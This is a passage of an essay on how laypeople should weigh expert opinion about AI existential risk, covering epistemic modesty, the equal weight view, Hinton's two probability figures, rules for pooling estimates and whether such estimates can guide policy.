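Gregory Lewis, who has worked on the risk of biological catastrophes, defends a very strong form of modesty, in which a person's own conviction should count for no more than that of any other equally good judge (Lewis 2017, *In defence of epistemic modesty*). In his example, Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees and have told each other all their reasons. Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice is 40% sure. Oliver, who knows nothing about trees, should say 60%, because he has no reason to favour either of them.

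Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should say 60% too. If Adam goes back up to 70% because the shape of the leaves still seems convincing, he counts that evidence twice, since his original 80% already reflected it.

When other people know much more, Lewis recommends moving almost all the way to their view. He compares an amateur's opinion to a sundial and an expert's to an atomic clock, and nobody who can read the clock would average the two. When experts disagree, he advises having little confidence in any answer, even after a few months of study. One more amateur's opinion on a question that divides economists would give other people little reason to change their minds, and Lewis thinks it gives the amateur no more reason than it gives them.

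Even when experts and novices share a bias, the experts still know more. Critics of deference often object that experts are biased, and Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts are vulnerable to much the same biases as novices, so their opinions don't deserve the special trust people give them. Lewis would ask such a critic, "How are you better?" In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters both did far better than educated members of the public, which also counts against Mizrahi.

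Lewis has more trouble saying which experts to follow. In the early 1940s, someone asking whether a vastly more powerful explosive was coming would have heard "no" from explosives specialists and "yes" from Manhattan Project physicists. For AI, the choice of group matters just as much. The median estimate was 0.38% among superforecasters, 5% among AI researchers and 25% among safety leaders, although the groups were asked different questions. Lewis suggests finding out which way opinions shift when the groups talk to each other. The 2022 tournament came close to testing this, and neither side's views changed much.

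He also suggests that people use their own judgement to work out which considerations matter, then defer to specialists on each one. For example, astronomers might once have seemed the experts on whether space travel was possible, but while they agreed with rocket scientists about the acceleration it required, they didn't know whether an engine could produce it. For AI, this would mean asking alignment researchers whether anyone can make a superintelligence's aims safe, and political scientists how fast governments respond to a crisis. People would still have to combine the answers, but that is easier than answering every question alone.

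The philosopher Neil Levy is even more doubtful about amateurs. In a paper on people who "do their own research", he accepts that contrarians often have good reason to be proud of thinking for themselves. But he argues that laypeople who investigate technical questions are likely to end up knowing less than if they had believed the experts. He recommends that they investigate to understand a question rather than to settle it. Somebody who reads Carlsmith's six claims this way will learn what the two sides disagree about, but won't be able to tell whether 5% is the right total.

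Lewis's and Levy's arguments are strongest where real experts exist. If nobody has learned to predict extinctions, a layperson loses less by disagreeing with Hinton about extinction than about neural networks. But that doesn't make the layperson's own forecast any good.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman hopes that laypeople can choose between experts without settling the dispute themselves. He lists five kinds of evidence they might use:

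- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against their rivals'
- agreement from other experts
- assessments of the experts' competence by people qualified to judge it, including degrees and prizes
- the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' track records

A layperson usually can't tell whether a technical argument is sound, but can see whether each expert answers the other's objections. Goldman thinks an expert who always has a reply probably knows more than an opponent who often has none, though he admits that quick, polished answers may just reflect practice. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, objects that a well-prepared debater will always outshine a genuine expert who isn't also skilled at debate. Written exchanges are a better guide, because each side has time to find its best reply. Yudkowsky and Soares say that sceptics dismiss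 their concerns without much counterargument. That may be true of some sceptics, but Narayanan and Kapoor have written long essays and worked out with their opponents exactly where they disagree.

Agreement from other experts matters only to the extent that they reached their views independently, and few lists of signatories contain many independent opinions. Levy adds that scientists have to rely on one another. A biologist, for example, rightly accepts much of evolutionary theory on trust. An outsider who learns that AI safety researchers rely heavily on a few authors can't easily tell whether that reliance is healthy trust or groupthink.

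Degrees and prizes help us rule out cranks, but they don't help us choose between Hinton and LeCun, who shared an award. Levy points out that long-running disputes usually have impressive people on both sides, and that even those who spread doubt about climate change had an ally in Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. We can't choose by asking who has something to gain either, since almost everyone prominent in the AI debate does.

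Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because a question that only specialists can answer today may become easy later. His example is whether people in Santa Fe will see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130. In 2001 only an expert could say, but on that day anyone there will be able to check. LeCun's prediction about objects on tables was similar, since within about a year anyone could check it by asking a chatbot.

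A good record shows skill only at the kind of task the expert has done before. Levy's example is a mechanic who replaces a car's brake pads. If the new pads work well, the mechanic is good at fitting them, but the car may not have needed them. Similarly, Hinton's success with neural networks does not show that he is right about what they will do.

Levy concludes that people mostly use these kinds of evidence to extend the trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities will be impressed that Hinton is a professor, while someone who thinks the AI industry is a swindle will hold his years at Google against him. Both are looking at his credentials, and examining them more closely won't make the two agree. Levy would rather improve the signals people rely on, for example by making genuine experts more prominent than charlatans.

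He seems right about the AI dispute as a whole, which none of Goldman's five kinds of evidence can settle. Such evidence is more useful for narrower questions. For example, a layperson who doesn't understand alignment can still trust Evan Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence.

### When equals disagree

Philosophers call Lewis's treatment of Adam and Beatrice the equal weight view. On this view, a person who disagrees with an equally reliable judge of the same evidence should give both opinions the same weight. David Christensen gives the example of two friends, equally good at arithmetic, who each work out how much each person at a restaurant table owes. One is confident that it is $43 and the other that it is $45. Neither should insist on being right, because each knows that the other is just as likely to have made the mistake.

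Adam Elga defends the view with a similar test. Before seeing the other person's answer, someone should estimate how likely they are to be the one who is right if the two disagree. If their estimate is 50%, the disagreement itself gives them no reason to raise it.

Thomas Kelly objects that splitting the difference ignores the original evidence. For example, the evidence about AI might support a 20% chance of catastrophe. One expert reads it correctly and says 20%, while an equally able colleague misreads it and says 80%. If they both move to 50%, the expert who made no mistake ends up 30 points too high. Worse, if both had misread the evidence and said 80%, splitting the difference would give neither a reason to move, however badly they had reasoned. Kelly thinks people should consider both the evidence and each other's opinions, so the expert who reasoned well may be entitled to move less.

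Defenders of equal weight reply that the expert who reasoned well can't tell that they did, since the one who reasoned badly feels just as sure. That seems right, but Kelly's objection still matters to experts, who have evidence of their own to lose. It matters much less to a layperson, who, like Oliver, has only the experts' opinions to go on.

Elga admits that the view is hard to apply to messy disputes. Two people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related moral questions, so neither considers the other an equally good judge. Hinton and LeCun similarly disagree about how well language models understand the world and whether engineers will be able to control much smarter machines. Given his own views, each therefore has reasons to think the other's judgement is poor on this whole subject. An outsider who doesn't know which of them is right about the related questions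 can't use those reasons.

### Hinton's two figures

Hinton is an unusually clear example of an expert deferring to other experts. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes him putting the existential threat at "more than 50 percent" in 2024. He usually says 10% to 20%, and he explained at the time why he doesn't give the higher number: "I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less."

That is a large concession. If the people he had in mind averaged 5% and his own figure was exactly 50%, weighting the two figures equally would give 27.5%. To reach 20%, he must give his own opinion a third of the weight, and to reach 10%, a ninth. He is therefore treating himself as one of between three and nine equally good judges, which is modest for someone with a Nobel Prize. Kelly might think it too modest if Hinton has read the evidence correctly and the others haven't.

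Lewis recommends keeping two probabilities apart. The probability "by my lights" reflects only a person's own view of the evidence, while the probability "all things considered" also allows for what other people think. Hinton's first probability is more than 50%, and his second is 10% to 20%.

Lewis thinks experts should usually publish the number that reflects only their own view, so that others can combine opinions without counting any of them twice. Hinton instead adjusts his published number to account for other experts' views. Suppose three experts privately believe 50%, 5% and 1%, which average 18.7%. If the most worried of them publishes 15% out of respect for the others, a reader who averages the published figures gets 7%, because the two calmer experts' views count both in their own numbers and in their colleague's.

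But most people who hear Hinton on the news won't combine his number with anyone else's. For them, 10% to 20% summarizes informed opinion better than 50% does. Ideally, experts would give both figures and explain the difference, as Hinton did in 2024.

Neither figure is precise. TechSpot quotes Hinton as calling his 10% to 20% chance that machines take over "just a wild guess", but The Conversation reports the same range as the chance of human extinction within three decades. The Conversation also asked five experts whether AI poses an existential risk, and three said no. Those answers are hard to combine with Hinton's estimate, because someone who puts the risk at 1% could reasonably say either yes or no.

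### Two ways to average

Even when experts estimate the probability of the same event, there is more than one rule for pooling their estimates into a single probability. Three illustrative estimates of 0.4%, 5% and 25%, close to the medians for superforecasters, AI researchers and safety leaders, have a plain average of 10.1%.

Another common rule is to take the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of a 0.4% chance are 1 to 249, of a 5% chance 1 to 19, and of a 25% chance 1 to 3. Multiplying them and taking the cube root gives

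1 / ∛(249 × 19 × 3) ≈ 1 / 24.2

Odds of 1 to 24.2 are a probability of 4.0%, so the same three opinions give a combined risk of 10.1% under one rule and 4.0% under the other.

The plain average is the right rule for someone who thinks one of the three experts has the correct picture but has no idea which. Each estimate (25%, 5% and 0.4%) then has a one-third chance of being right, which makes the overall risk 10.1%. The pessimist contributes 8.3 of those 10.1 points. If the reader gave the pessimist only a 5% chance of being right and split the rest equally between the other two, the overall risk would be 3.8%.

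People defend the geometric mean when each estimate is a rough reading of the same underlying risk, with errors that multiply or divide the odds. An expert whose odds are ten times too high then cancels out one whose odds are ten times too low, whereas in a plain average the high one dominates. The geometric mean also gives the same result whether the experts update on new evidence before the reader pools their estimates, or the reader pools first and then updates. If all three experts learn something with a likelihood ratio of 3, both orders give 11.0%. With the plain average, updating first gives 21.6% and pooling first gives 25.3%.

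But the geometric mean is very sensitive to extreme opinions. In the session where he gave his two figures, Hinton said that Yudkowsky was 99.999% confident of the danger. If Anyone Builds It denies this and calls so many nines "an insane degree of confidence". The difference between 99% and 99.999% may sound trivial, but it isn't if someone adds Yudkowsky to the pool:

| Estimates | Plain average | Geometric mean of odds |
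|---|---|---|
| 0.4%, 5%, 25% | 10.1% | 4.0% |
| The same, plus 99% | 32.4% | 22.4% |
| The same, plus 99.999% | 32.6% | 62.0% |
| The same, plus one in a million | 7.6% | 0.3% |

A single sceptic who says one in a million can also pull the geometric mean close to zero, so anyone who uses it to combine AI experts' estimates has to decide whether the extreme ones are serious. The median, which is 5% for the original three estimates, avoids this problem but ignores how far away the other estimates are.

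Both rules give a result between the lowest and highest estimates, which can be wrong when experts have separate evidence. If two experts both started at 1%, and each then found different evidence that raised their estimate to 5%, someone who combined their discoveries should go to about 21.5%, because each discovery multiplies the odds by more than five. If both had started at 20% and each had found different evidence that lowered their estimate to 5%, the combined estimate should be about 1.1%. Two experts who both say 5% can therefore justify very different conclusions, depending on where they began and how much of their evidence they share, and surveys almost never ask about either.

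No pooling rule can remove an error that all the experts share. Trying several rules is probably the best way to get a rough idea of the risk. If a decision would be the same at a 4% risk as at a 10% risk, there is no need to choose between the two estimates.

### Small probabilities and enormous stakes

Many people who worry about AI think the exact probability of extinction hardly matters. *If Anyone Builds It* describes a 5% chance of killing everyone as "far beyond the threat level you would need" to justify shutting down the whole field of AI immediately. With eight billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and even a 0.4% chance amounts to 32 million. Few people would board an aeroplane with a 5% chance of crashing, and governments ban products that are far less dangerous.

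The aeroplane comparison leaves out what people would lose by staying at home. Someone who needed urgent surgery in another city might accept a 5% risk of a crash if the alternative was a 10% risk of dying. More importantly, the figure of 400 million deaths measures the danger, but a government needs to know how much a particular policy would reduce it. Shutting down AI research in one country might reduce the risk very little if other countries carried on.

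Some people make the stakes larger still by counting everyone who might ever be born. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal happiness outweighs any earthly sacrifice. If the future could contain a thousand trillion people, a one-in-a-billion chance of losing it amounts to an expected loss of a million lives, and almost any restriction on AI would seem justified. But the same arithmetic would favour building advanced AI as fast as possible if someone claimed a one-in-a-billion chance that only it can save humanity from an asteroid or a plague.

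This is a good reason to distrust arguments based on minute probabilities, but 5% isn't minute. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a well-founded estimate of even a 1% risk of catastrophe would justify spending vastly more on prevention and considering drastic measures such as stopping AI development. That is why they dispute the estimates themselves.

### Whether the numbers are good enough for policy

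Narayanan and Kapoor say that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The most common is to count similar events. An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, and the exact choice of drivers won't matter much. No earlier event is similar enough to extinction by AI. People have tried using the extinction of animal species or the Industrial Revolution, but we can't learn from either whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal similarly argues that counting the deaths AI has caused so far would probably suggest a very low risk of extinction, but only from today's AI, and people are worried about future AI.

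A forecaster can also calculate a probability from a reliable theory. This works fairly well for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know roughly how the frequency falls as the size rises, so they can estimate how often a huge one will strike. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests around the world. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and governments will develop.

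That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". People may reasonably trust a forecaster's hunches about elections if earlier ones were accurate, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record can't show whether someone is good at estimating very small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability, and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Yet telling the two apart with 95% confidence would take about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

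Narayanan and Kapoor also think the estimates are probably too high. Under the first of those scoring rules, a forecaster who says 0% is penalised infinitely if the event happens, while one who says 1% is barely penalised if it doesn't. A forecaster who is unsure whether a risk is 0.01% or 1% will therefore say 1%. They add that people who fear AI are more likely to take up forecasting.

Their objection is partly political. They think a democratic government shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A minister who forbids a company to release a model has to be able to explain why, and "experts guessed 5%" is a poor explanation. Officials may also disagree about what such a number means. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, gave a p(doom) of 15% and called herself an optimist. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist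 only if their figure were about a thousand times lower.

Nobody can verify expert estimates of AI risk, but that doesn't mean the risk is small. Suppose a model's estimate of the risk is one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model is badly wrong and the true risk is 5%. The overall risk is then about 0.05%, some 500 times the model's estimate. Unreliable estimates are a reason to consider a wide range of probabilities, including high ones.

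One reader made a similar point in a comment on the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they could know this. They recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible. The reader asked whether governments shouldn't also choose policies that help if the risk is high.

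Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people who want to restrict others' freedom have to justify their risk estimates, while people who don't want restrictions have no such duty. This is reasonable when the only people at risk are those who chose to take the risk. It is less convincing when a company's decision might endanger everyone else, because a government that allows the company to continue is also relying on a guess about the danger.

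Another reader pointed out that experts on both sides lack a clear baseline for estimating AI risk. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids by assuming that nobody tries to deflect one, and then work out how much a deflection programme would help. Nobody can say what the risk from AI would be "without safety measures", because companies already try to make their models controllable for customers who want products that do as they ask. An expert who puts the risk at 20% without explaining what they expect governments to do gives those governments very little help.

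### What a warning can justify

One way to use unreliable probabilities is to start with the decision. A doctoral researcher whom Marcus has quoted argues that p(doom) matters only for its effect on particular choices, so the first step is to work out how high the risk would have to be to change those choices.

A government that values each of the world's eight billion lives at $1 million would put the cost of extinction at $8,000 trillion. Such a government might consider a $10 billion programme to test advanced AI and prepare for accidents, and a pause in AI development that would cost $5 trillion in lost income and delayed medicines. If each policy removed one hundredth of the risk of extinction from AI, the programme would be worth its cost at any risk above 0.0125%, and the pause at any risk above 6.25%.

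| Risk of extinction | Value of removing a hundredth of it | Worth $10 billion? | Worth $5 trillion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | $0.32 trillion | Yes | No |
| 4.0% (geometric mean) | $3.2 trillion | Yes | No |
| 10.1% (plain average) | $8.1 trillion | Yes | Yes |
| 25% | $20 trillion | Yes | Yes |

Even the least worried expert's estimate is high enough to justify the programme. Whether the pause is justified depends on which expert is right, or on which pooling rule the government uses. It also depends on every other assumption. For example, a pause that removed a tenth of the risk would be justified even at 0.7%, but one that only moved the research to a country with weaker rules might not be justified at 25%.

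The warnings therefore need only be credible to justify investigating, monitoring and preparing. Governments can pay for research on alignment, require companies to report dangerous incidents, let independent evaluators test new models, and plan for an attack or accident involving AI. Much of this would be useful even if the risk of extinction were negligible, because AI can also help criminals or disrupt important services. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would be useful in either case. Investigation may also show who is right, since some test results would worry even the sceptics.

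Reporting rules cost small companies proportionally more than large ones, and a badly designed test may reassure people about a dangerous model. But a government can fix these problems fairly easily, so it can adopt such measures before the experts agree.

Besides showing that AI is dangerous, supporters of a pause or a ban have to show that other countries would comply, or that the policy would help even if they didn't. They have to explain what would happen to people whose illnesses AI might have cured. They also have to decide how much future generations count, and whether it is wrong to expose people to a risk they never agreed to take. This lack of consent may be the best moral argument for a ban, because most of the people whom superintelligence might kill have had no say in whether anyone builds it. Someone can be right about the danger without being an authority on these questions,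 since none of them is about neural networks.

Hinton's views show that how dangerous AI is and what to do about it can be quite separate questions. In May 2023 he called AI an existential risk that was close enough for people to be working very hard on it, but he also said that a pause was "utterly unrealistic", according to Fortune (2023). More than 1,100 prominent people had just signed a letter asking for one. They and Hinton broadly agreed that AI could be dangerous, but disagreed about whether companies and governments would stop. Two years later he signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. Someone who deferred to him on the danger in 2023 had no particular reason to defer to him on the pause or, later, on the prohibition.

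That prohibition would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build superintelligence safely. If LeCun thought they could and Hinton didn't, a government would have to decide which scientists count and how many must agree. Months of argument changed few minds in the 2022 tournament, so a ban that depends on experts agreeing could last much longer than some of its supporters intend.
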